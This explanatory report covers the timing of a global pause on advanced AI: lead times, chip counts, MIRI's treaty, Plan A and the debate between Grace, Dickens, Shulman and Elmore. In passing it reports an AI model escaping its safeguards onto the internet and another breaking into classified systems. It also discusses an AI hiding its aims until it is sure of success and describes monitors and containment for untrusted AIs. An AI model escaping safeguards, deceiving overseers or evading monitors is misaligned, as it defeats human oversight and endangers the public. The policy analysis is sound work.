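# When a global pause on advanced AI development would have to begin

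## What a global pause is and what its timing depends on

A global pause on advanced AI, sometimes called a moratorium, would be an agreement among the states able to build the most capable AI systems to stop developing more capable ones for a time and to let each other check that they have stopped. Supporters want one because AI may be gaining capability faster than people are learning to control it. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human help, "has come a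 lot closer in recent months".

When a global pause would have to begin depends on how developers build AI systems, how many chips exist worldwide, and how long governments would take to reach an agreement. This is a separate question from whether to pause at all, which much of the argument is about.

### What would stop

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model gives good answers. Running the finished model to answer questions is a separate process called inference. A pause would stop the training of models more capable than the current best, but it need not stop people from using existing models.

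In October 2026, a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three members of the group, all professors at Berkeley, explained in Mint that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, while governments phased out the older chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, a member of the group, describes a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years. Even a stop that long is a pause if the parties expect to lift it.

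A slowdown is an agreed limit on the speed of AI progress that does not stop it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and expected that progress would "still seem fast". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The dangerous system still arrives under a slowdown, but later, whereas a pause keeps pushing that arrival back for as long as the pause holds.

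A company can also stop on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so with most of its capable models in September 2026, after one of them got past its safeguards and onto the internet. Such a halt can start the day a chief executive orders it, but it doesn't bind rivals.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A pause would be temporary and set a much lower limit, prohibiting systems more capable than the best one in existence on the day it took effect. The start date would therefore also determine how capable the AI is that the world keeps and uses until the pause ends.

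### Talks, triggers and the day the halt begins

The start of a pause may mean the day governments open talks or the day developers have to stop training. The lead time runs from the decision to seek a pause until one is in force and verified. In that time, negotiators have to agree on which training runs the pause covers, someone has to find and register the chips, and inspectors have to get access to the buildings that house them.

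Recent diplomacy on much smaller matters gives some sense of how long agreeing to a pause could take. In late September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In mid-November the notification mechanism that their officials had discussed was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes G20 leaders will adopt at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Even if they do, a year will have passed between proposal and signature, for a text that requires nobody to stop training or hand over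 a chip. Frightened governments could probably move faster, and Burnham himself said that the world could not wait for the summit to act. But counting chips and installing inspectors is physical work that may not go much faster even when governments are frightened.

If dangerous systems are four years away and the lead time is two years, governments have two years to decide. If the lead time is longer than the time left, the halt comes too late, whatever start date negotiators agree on.

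A pause agreement can include a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts the pause, such as an AI system passing a certain test or a training run exceeding a certain size. States would sign early and pause only when the condition was met. Amodei has suggested something similar for single models. Under his checkpoints, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a defined capability threshold would go no further until there was evidence that it had specific safety properties.

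A trigger saves time only if the inspections are ready before it fires. If it only starts negotiations, the full lead time still lies ahead, at the worst moment. Outsiders also have to be able to detect the trigger condition early enough to act on it. A test that AI systems pass one month before they become dangerous is of little use if shutting down training takes three months.

The end of a pause can also depend on a condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capability limits that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, as Fauchet (2026) recounts in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*.

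### Computing, chips and better methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Analysts compare the computing capacity of different machines in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

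These figures let us calculate how long a training run takes on a given number of chips. Ten thousand H100-equivalents perform 10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The same run takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips and a little over three years on 1,000. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a third of their rated speed, the 10,000 chips would need almost a year.

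Chips and time can thus substitute for each other, so a violator of a pause who has few chips can still finish a large run if nobody notices for long enough. Whether this is practical depends on the size of the run. The Berkeley professors in Mint concede that small-scale training on one computer may be impossible to detect, but they estimate that going significantly beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of autumn 2026, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If those chips were H100-equivalents, 300,000 of them running for six months would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly fifty times the run in the example above.

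The compute stock is all the AI chips that exist at a given time. It limits what anyone could train if a pause broke down. Factories add to it every month, so the later a pause begins, the more chips inspectors would have to find and account for. The same three professors accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips that can be used for training.

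Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less computing. Developers have found designs that send each piece of text through only part of the model, which cuts the operations per step. They also choose training data that improve the model more per page, and train small models on the answers of large ones. These savings multiply, so a method that saves a third of the computing and another that saves half together leave a third of the original amount. Because researchers keep what they have learned, the computing needed for a given capability falls year after year, at a rate that is in dispute. Cheaper chips are a separate gain, because they lower the price of each FLOP rather than the number needed.

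The starting date of a pause matters mainly because nobody can take back a published method, whereas inspectors can count chips and a treaty can take them out of use. A made-up example shows how the date matters.

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP today, and that inspectors can count on finding any operation of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but not smaller ones. That size is the enforcement breakdown point. A hidden site just below it performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly a thirtieth of the compute required. If better methods halve that requirement every year, then after five years a violator could secretly train the system at such a site within a year.

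If the pause does nothing to slow research on methods, the gap closes five years from today whether the pause starts now or in two years. A pause that starts today therefore lasts five years before it fails, and one that starts in two years lasts three.

Suppose instead that the pause slows research on methods, say because it shuts down the large experiments from which researchers learn, and that each halving now takes two years. A pause that starts today then holds for ten years. If it starts two years from now, two halvings will already have happened. The remaining three take six years, so the pause fails in year eight. Waiting two years therefore shortens the pause by four years and gives a violator its chance two years sooner. The more a pause slows the improvement of methods, the more valuable an early start is. If it barely slows that improvement, the case for starting early has to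 rest on other reasons, such as the growth of the compute stock or the danger of the systems that developers would build in the meantime.

The Berkeley professors also think the length of their proposed pause would depend on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. They say it could last a decade or more, and they accept that violations could become easier to hide as efficiency improves.

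### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signers asked every AI developer to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. According to Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

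No leading lab stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration did not call for a pause. By September 2026 OpenAI had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

The letter had obvious gaps as a plan for timing. It called for the pause to start immediately, which left no time to reach an agreement or arrange inspections. It was hard for outsiders to check whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", since OpenAI had not published how much computing GPT-4 took to train. The signers appealed first to companies, which had no way to hold one another to a promise. Later proposals for a global pause are largely attempts to fill these gaps.

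### Where things stand in December 2026

No global pause is in force, and the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and President Xi did agree that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement records the agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that, by Trump's account, both leaders want regulations, so his position is less settled than that quotation suggests. Burnham's compact contains four safeguards, including human control and independent assessment, but no pause. Britain also needs the support of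 Washington and Beijing, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Ministers from several EU countries called on 1 December for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News's *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Legislation has largely stalled in Washington, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked on 30 November for limits that stop short of a general pause.

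People hold four main views on when a pause should begin. Some want it as soon as states can arrange it, because every month adds chips and better methods that a later pause would have to contain. Others would wait until AI is near human level, meaning that it does most intellectual work as well as skilled people, because they expect safety research on such systems to be far more useful than research on weaker ones. A third group wants governments to negotiate and set up inspections now, but pause development only when an agreed trigger occurs. A fourth group would accept a brief pause or none, because they expect a long one to fail or to give the lead to whoever cheats.

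## The case for pausing as soon as possible

People who want an immediate pause argue that governments will take a long time to stop AI development, that nobody can say beforehand which model will be too dangerous to build, and that stopping will get harder as AI improves. They need not think that today's AI could wipe out humanity. NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Sanders urged Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI.

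Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, published a short version of the case in the early summer of 2026. She starts with four reasons people give her for pausing later. The first is that if the pause comes at the last possible moment, safety researchers will have the most advanced AI to help them during it. The second is that the world may have only so much "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and an early pause would use it up. The third is that the public may turn against safety work in general if AI doesn't look very dangerous once the pause is under way, especially if the economy has suffered. The fourth is that today's models aren't dangerous yet. Grace doubts all four, though she claims only that her own answers are at least as likely to be true.

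### How quickly a halt could begin

Grace argues against waiting until the last possible moment to pause, because governments can't stop AI development at the exact moment they choose. A pause would not take effect immediately, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. To time the pause, governments would also have to know at what point AI becomes dangerous.

Arms control gives some idea of how long the lead time could be. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation, and it entered into force in 1994. Those dates come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of Grace's readers sketched a similar course for AI, in which campaigners first win over policymakers and the public while specialists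 work out how to track chips. A first round of talks then fails, a second succeeds, and governments agree to a pause that starts two years later. The reader estimates that the first stages have already taken several years.

Others replied that governments can move much faster than this. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had to disable both. A reader took this as a sign that a frightened American government could shut down development at home very rapidly. The reader guessed that ordering the big American labs to stop might achieve 80% of what a proper pause would, and that officials could settle the details afterwards.

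The export order stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A ban on release alone could even do harm, because outsiders could no longer examine systems that a company keeps improving in private. Still, a government that can shut off a product within days can probably halt a training run too, and OpenAI's own halt in September shows that a company can do it. Grace's critics seem to be right on the narrow question of how fast one country could stop its own developers.

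The same reader conceded that a global pause would take longer because it would need an arrangement with China. The two governments would have to convince each other that the danger is real and agree on how to monitor a halt. The reader suggested that the United States stop first and threaten to restart if China didn't negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Negotiators would then have about half a year to reach an agreement, while START took nine years. Fear might speed them up a great deal, but a plan to wait for an emergency depends on that happening.

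### Whether a first pause makes a second one easier

Grace rejects the idea that a pause now would use up the chance of one later. She argues that many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and that an actual pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave mechanisms in place for the next one. She adds that people about to take the most important action in the world shouldn't be trying it for the first time.

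The worry about "pausing credit" matters most when a country or company pauses alone. It can pause only until its rivals catch up, so each month it uses now is a month it won't have later. One of Grace's readers pointed out that people usually have this lead in mind, and knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months. If an agreement binds every serious competitor, there is no lead to lose, and most of the objection no longer applies.

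Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could advance, discussed the timing of a pause in an online exchange. He finds it reasonable to think of pauses as a limited supply if one worries about irresponsible developers catching up, or if a pause conflicts with the wish of people now alive to survive. Presumably he means that advanced AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. A global pause would have the same drawback. Davidson accepts that pausing today might make a later pause more likely, but he thinks it could do the opposite if people saw nothing concretely useful come out of it. He says that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4, as the open letter of March 2023 asked.

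His example shows a limit to Grace's argument, because a first pause helps a later one mainly if governments use it to set up inspections. Six months of voluntary restraint in 2023, with no inspectors and no register of chips, would have left little for a later pause to build on. Governments could also set up inspections without pausing, so this part of her case supports early preparation more strongly than it supports an early halt.

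A premature pause might also discredit the idea. One reader put the odds at about even that pausing early would make a later pause less likely. If the pause were unilateral, China might catch up. Interest groups could also point out, probably correctly, that stopping had done little to reduce any immediate risk. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent funder and strategist in AI safety, wrote in *We're not ready* that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause, which might end with faster progress and with its advocates seeming to have cried wolf. A global pause would keep rivals from catching up, but it could still discredit the idea, since an uneventful year would look the same to voters whether one country had stopped or all of them had.

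Grace's readers debated this point by comparing it to Covid. One sceptic doubted that the world is better prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2020, because lockdowns caused a backlash and opponents have had years to organise. Another reader answered that, unlike a lockdown, a pause in AI research would go almost unnoticed in daily life. A third suggested that the next response could improve on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced vaccines quickly. The sceptic then allowed that Covid had probably helped the science while harming public attitudes, but admitted having no data to support this impression.

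If that impression is right, a first pause would leave governments better at pausing but might leave voters less willing to do it again. The claim that hardly anyone would notice also looks too strong, because Scher and colleagues expect their proposed agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets. The comparison is relevant to domestic support for any pause, global or unilateral, but less relevant to the added difficulty of a global one, which is that several governments would have to agree a second time.

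Grace takes nearly the opposite view of the danger of a backlash. She thinks the public already strongly dislikes AI but feels powerless because people believe nobody can steer technological progress, and that they would become more active if they saw institutions do so. A reader objected that people are ambivalent, since they fear a catastrophe but also keep AI apps at the top of the download charts. Grace offers no evidence on how far public opinion would push governments. Public opinion also probably counts for more in Washington than in Beijing, and a global pause needs both governments.

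### Waiting for certainty

Grace responds to the claim that AI isn't dangerous yet by arguing that some models already seem somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. By the time people are confident about the danger, it will be very late to start work on a pause. This argument is stronger for a global pause than for an order to domestic companies, because a global pause has a longer lead time.

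Events since 2023 give her some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that it broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. That is a serious danger, but Mythos is a long way from a system that could take control from humanity, and people who would wait for such a system before pausing can accept everything Rudd said.

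Some people are counting on a warning shot, an accident bad enough to frighten governments into acting but not so bad that they can't recover. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, 2026), Miotti tells governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warnings are unlikely to be clear and will help far more if people start preparing now. One of Grace's readers noted that an AI smarter than its makers would have good reason to give no warning and wait until it was sure of success.

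That last possibility is hard to test, and the argument shouldn't depend on it alone. But a warning shot would have to be clear to several governments at once and leave them enough time to act, and an accident could easily be too ambiguous or come too late.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's immediate halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, makes the most absolute version of the case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty starts from the belief that if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Development would probably pass a point of no return along the way, after which AI systems would have disempowered people and nobody could correct the mistake. The agreement would halt all work that advances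 the frontier of general AI because nobody knows where that point lies, according to MIRI's announcement of the 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress might carry developers past the point of no return quickly.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also want developers to stop before training a dangerous system. Until then, a treaty can concentrate on training, which needs large numbers of chips. Once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, inspectors must also control how people use it, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require much more invasive measures. The same applies to a system that can automate much of AI research, because it could find methods that make up for the restricted hardware. Delay would also give governments time to build large secret computing facilities, which they think probably don't exist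 yet.

The Mythos affair suggests that the distinction between controlling training and controlling use is already breaking down, because Washington's export order restricted use. Even a pause that began now might have to limit some uses of existing models, though far fewer than a pause that began after another few years of progress.

MIRI's reasoning still leaves open when a halt should begin. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one. They say many experts hold that figure, but it covers all future advances in AI. The starting date depends on how much of the danger would come from the next year or two of development. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly but is ten years away could see little to lose in waiting two years. MIRI answers that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so limits should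 be set too low rather than too high. Anyone who accepts that answer has reason to support stopping well before the expected danger, and how long before depends on how uncertain the timing is.

A note to the draft treaty discusses governments that might prefer to start with gentler measures, which would let research continue for now but keep open the option of shutting it down. The drafters advise against this because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and aren't confident that it will get much clearer before it is too late. They add, however, that MIRI's technical governance team is preparing proposals for governments that choose the slower course.

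MIRI's other publications are more open to that course. In a 2024 briefing on extinction risk, MIRI urged governments to build an "off-switch" promptly, so that they could shut development down if they ever found the will. Its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, again puts the off switch first, with an internationally coordinated halt "at some point in the future". Scher and colleagues describe a path from joint declarations to data sharing to a full ban, but call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They also write that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist. MIRI probably wants a halt now but has little expectation of getting one, which makes preparation the useful thing to do in the meantime.

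### Why pausing at human level could be harder

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Michael Dickens, 2026) builds on Grace's argument with four reasons to expect a pause at human level to be harder than one now.

The most obvious pressure against a pause is money. AI that can do most jobs would be worth an enormous amount, so companies would have stronger reasons to keep developing it and to lobby against a pause. Every government that would have to sign a global agreement would face this pressure. It already exists, and Dickens claims only that it will grow.

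He also argues that AI smart enough to speed up safety research will also speed up AI progress, probably by more, because developers can easily measure gains in capability and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will find that work much harder to catch. This is his strongest argument against a late global pause, since a pause that began at human level and left existing models in use would let anyone who wanted to cheat use them for research around the clock.

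Dickens says another of his points is mainly about unilateral pauses. Some people want careful developers to stay ahead until the last minute and then use their lead for safety work, when AI can help with it most. But a company in that position would have to weigh the certain collapse of its profits against a harm that is only possible, knowing that a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Dickens doesn't expect companies to judge the risk fairly under that pressure. A binding agreement would remove much of this problem, because rivals would have to stop too.

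Lastly, cheap machine labour that anyone can copy would change the economy so much that plans made today might no longer work. Dickens grants that this change could also help bring about a pause, mainly because people already dislike AI and will dislike it far more if it takes their jobs. He thinks unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the economic temptation, and hopes it does, but he doesn't see this as a reason to put off trying.

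Dickens compares how hard each pause would be to get but not how much good each would do, which is where Davidson disagrees. Davidson tentatively guesses that a pause would plausibly be ten times as beneficial once AI can help substantially with the problems the pause is meant to solve, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. If a later pause is ten times as beneficial, it is the better choice unless it is less than a tenth as likely to happen. Dickens would have to show either that waiting lowers the odds that much or that a later pause would do less good than Davidson thinks. The example of the researcher in the garage may support the second claim, because a pause that anyone can secretly break gives safety researchers less time.

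### What "pause now" would mean

The most basic complaint under Grace's post was that "pause now" could mean many things, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, a moratorium on data centres in a single country, or a ban on better scores on a particular test. One reader added that the pause governments adopted might exempt intelligence agencies. Another defended Grace by reading her question as a challenge to anyone who would favour some sort of pause later to give a good reason not to do it now.

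That challenge works if the same pause is available at both dates. The president can order American companies to pause at any time. A global pause with inspections isn't available yet, so a global pause "now" can only mean that governments start arranging one now and stop development when it is ready. The vagueness is also a bigger problem for a global pause, because a president can revise an order, but governments won't sign a treaty until it spells out what it forbids.

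Advocates of an early pause also have to explain how it would end. One of Grace's readers thought that a pause without agreed conditions for lifting it had no chance of being accepted. Another feared that the regulator would never lift it, and pointed to nuclear power, where in this reader's view officials had every incentive to prevent accidents and none to allow new plants. Scher and colleagues are much more specific than Grace. They propose a fixed ceiling on the computing used in any training run, and they list several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of control. They accept that this could take decades, so their proposal is unlikely to reassure people who fear a permanent ban.

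Dickens says in a footnote that by the time governments have the support and rules they need, pausing "as soon as possible" may mean pausing "at human level". If he is right, people who want to stop now and people who want to stop later have the same work to do for the next few years. Davidson says he supports efforts to get closer to a pause. The two groups would disagree if the US and China were ready to pause sooner than anyone expects.

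## The case for waiting until AI is near human level

Some people would delay a halt even if Washington and Beijing were ready for one today. They think a year of pause does far more good once AI can do safety research itself and researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The most detailed version of this view is *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, which makes forecasts and is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

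### What a late pause would buy

A pause mainly provides time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when nobody is watching. Nobody knows how much of this research it would take to make superintelligence safe. One of Plan A's co-authors guesses that it might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. If he is even roughly right, people could not finish the work without help from AI during any pause that governments would accept.

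Kokotajlo made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He doubted that a decade of purely human research would be enough, but thought it plausible that a billion AI researchers could solve the problem in a few years if they thought 100 times as fast as people and were honestly trying to help. Each would do five centuries of thinking in five years, although computing speed would still limit their experiments. He thought a few months would probably be too short even with that help, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs.

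The co-author also worries that findings about one kind of AI may not carry over to the next. He asks readers to imagine a long slowdown before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent it studying systems that developers were about to abandon. But the same reasoning counts against waiting for human-level AI. Kokotajlo thinks the design might change several times between now and superintelligence, and if it changes after the pause, much of what researchers learned during it may become outdated.

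An agreement would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models work through problems in written steps, which monitors can read for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in internal numbers might be more efficient but much harder to check. A company that gave up that efficiency on its own would fall behind, but the parties to a verified agreement could all ban such models and make up the difference with more computing. This benefit exists only while somebody is still training new models, so it favours a slowdown over a full stop.

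### Plan A's dates

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. By then AI systems are close to taking over AI research, and the AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The two governments track down almost all the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that both sides can inspect, and then allow development to continue.

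In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, explains what happens next. Existing companies keep training commercial models under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate and time. People everywhere get access to the results. Companies must also publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and other firms can catch up. The stock of chips keeps growing, with arrangements to destroy the new ones if the deal collapses.

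Plan A slows AI development for about five years and pauses it only in the mid-2030s, at "top-expert-dominating AI". These systems do intellectual work as well as the best human experts, but faster and more cheaply. Even the slowdown would feel very fast. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Waiting for human-level AI before pausing therefore means accepting most of the upheaval it would bring.

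Because developers don't assume that the AI systems are trustworthy, during the pause they keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and they have AIs from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour. The AI researchers begin by helping to make AI honest enough for people to trust it with harder alignment work. In the scenario, this goes well enough that around 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

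The authors also considered stopping everything at the start, which they call Plan S, for "shut it all down". They are sympathetic to it but think such an agreement would be unstable. Alexander's main worry about going slowly is that treaties collapse. He points to New START, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. He also worries that a country could train a dangerous system on hidden chips. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take somewhat more than a decade. If an agreement is likely to last only ten or twenty years, its parties have reason to spend those years working on the AI that helps them most.

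That reasoning is a problem for Plan A, because a late pause puts the most valuable years at the end, when the agreement is least likely to still be in force. One member of the team estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal breaks down or badly decays within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, there would be a 29% chance that the deal had already failed after five years, about when the pause was due to begin.

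The dates also leave less time than they seem to. In the July interview Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will have fully automated AI research, which would make a deal struck in 2029 too late. The authors chose a date because a scenario needs one, and they write that they would like governments to adopt something like the plan soon. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to have ready, so even governments that favour a late pause would have to start work between now and the end of 2027 to have it in place by the end of 2028.

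### Whether a slowdown can come too early

In an essay defending the plan, the co-author who worries about changes of design argues that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments run badly, can leave the world worse off than no slowdown. It might use up the political will for a pause, or a careful country's lead over its rivals. Companies might also build so many chips in the meantime that AI advances dangerously fast once the slowdown ends. He would prefer five well-run years to a ten-year pause at a low level of capability in which nobody studied the relevant systems or paid for safer methods.

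He puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well. He puts it at 50% for a cruder ten-year slowdown that harshly limits computing for everyone, including safety researchers, and at 20% for no slowdown.

These numbers are one co-author's judgments, and not all his colleagues are as optimistic. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The 15% and 95% figures may be compatible, because the 95% applies only if governments carry out the plan well. The co-author who gave the 95% figure also sees a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the parties to the deal or comes close enough to force them to act.

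The estimates also don't directly show when to start, since the two slowdowns differ in how governments run them, not when they begin. In the co-author's estimates, even the crude slowdown more than doubles the chance of a great future compared with doing nothing, and he says that a simple slowdown is probably better than none. So although he claims that an early slowdown can do net harm, his own numbers don't make that the likely outcome.

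These figures give some idea of how much risk is worth taking to get the better version. Suppose governments could either have the crude slowdown for certain or hold out for a well-run one and risk getting none. If holding out succeeds with probability p, the chance of a great future is 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p), which exceeds the crude slowdown's 0.50 only if p is above 40%. The threshold would be higher if a failed attempt left the world worse off than no attempt, as he fears it could. Since the authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, a government that accepted all of these figures should take the crude slowdown if offered it.

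Most of the difference between 95% and 50% seems to come from whether regulators can tell safety research from capability research, and so allow one while restricting the other. The co-author hopes that publishing all research would make this possible, because auditors and rival companies could examine each company's work. Someone would still have to decide each year how far to raise the limit, and when to stop raising it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no decision procedures. That seems to be a serious gap, because the plan tells governments to keep going until AI reaches a certain level, and companies and countries benefiting from the growth would have reasons to argue that AI had not reached it yet.

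### Carl Shulman and Holly Elmore

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, argued against an early pause in a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a global pause, objected to any talk of delaying a pause or timing it perfectly. She thinks that is the unrealistic part and that it makes consensus harder to reach.

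Shulman replied that his most important argument was about the race between countries. He argued that a tighter race as the world reaches AGI leaves everyone less room to be careful. If the United States slows down early and alone, China closes the gap and the US is less able to pause "when it counts". He compared this to NATO destroying its nuclear weapons at once and leaving itself open to extortion by Russia and China. His earlier comments were about the open letter of March 2023, which he thought would have bound only the leading American lab and done nothing to stop China from catching up in chips or methods.

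Elmore answered that this made much more sense as an argument about unilateral pauses, and her organisation wants an international one. She personally thought that even a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause, because other countries copy American research and would take longer to reach the same results without it. Another participant had made a similar point. Shulman granted that there was some truth in it, but thought the gap would still close on balance and most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less.

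Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, members of the AI Futures Project, have since come closer to Elmore on copying. In Plan A they had put the agreement with China before any serious domestic regulation. A month later, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), they wrote that it may be better to start with American rules and widen them afterwards. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. They don't show that this would keep the gap from closing, which was Shulman's point.

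A global pause would leave no such gap to close, and Shulman told Elmore that her full demand should be an international agreement. He still thinks it quite possible that no global deal ever comes, and that campaigners should avoid intermediate goals that would help a little with a deal but do great harm without one.

Elmore answers that people are already in too much danger, so "You pause FIRST, then sort out the technical details." A global pause can't follow that order closely, because governments won't sign a treaty until it spells out what it forbids. Her point about timing is harder to answer, because nobody in the exchange explained how governments would recognise the right moment for a late pause.

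### Evidence that AI can do safety research

Waiting for stronger AI makes sense only if it will do useful alignment research, and several experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether it will. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced problems such as political bias in other models with minimal human help.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is about a harder problem, in which a weaker AI model has to train a stronger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people have to train AI smarter than they are. A method is scored by how much of the performance gap it closes between the weak teacher and a perfectly taught strong model. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap in five days, at a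 cost of about $18,000, while human researchers closed 23% in seven days.

The broadest test came in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Anthropic had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users, and obeying prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The agents had to use post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. They tested methods and improved them. Researchers then measured what fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method had closed, and whether the model had become less capable.

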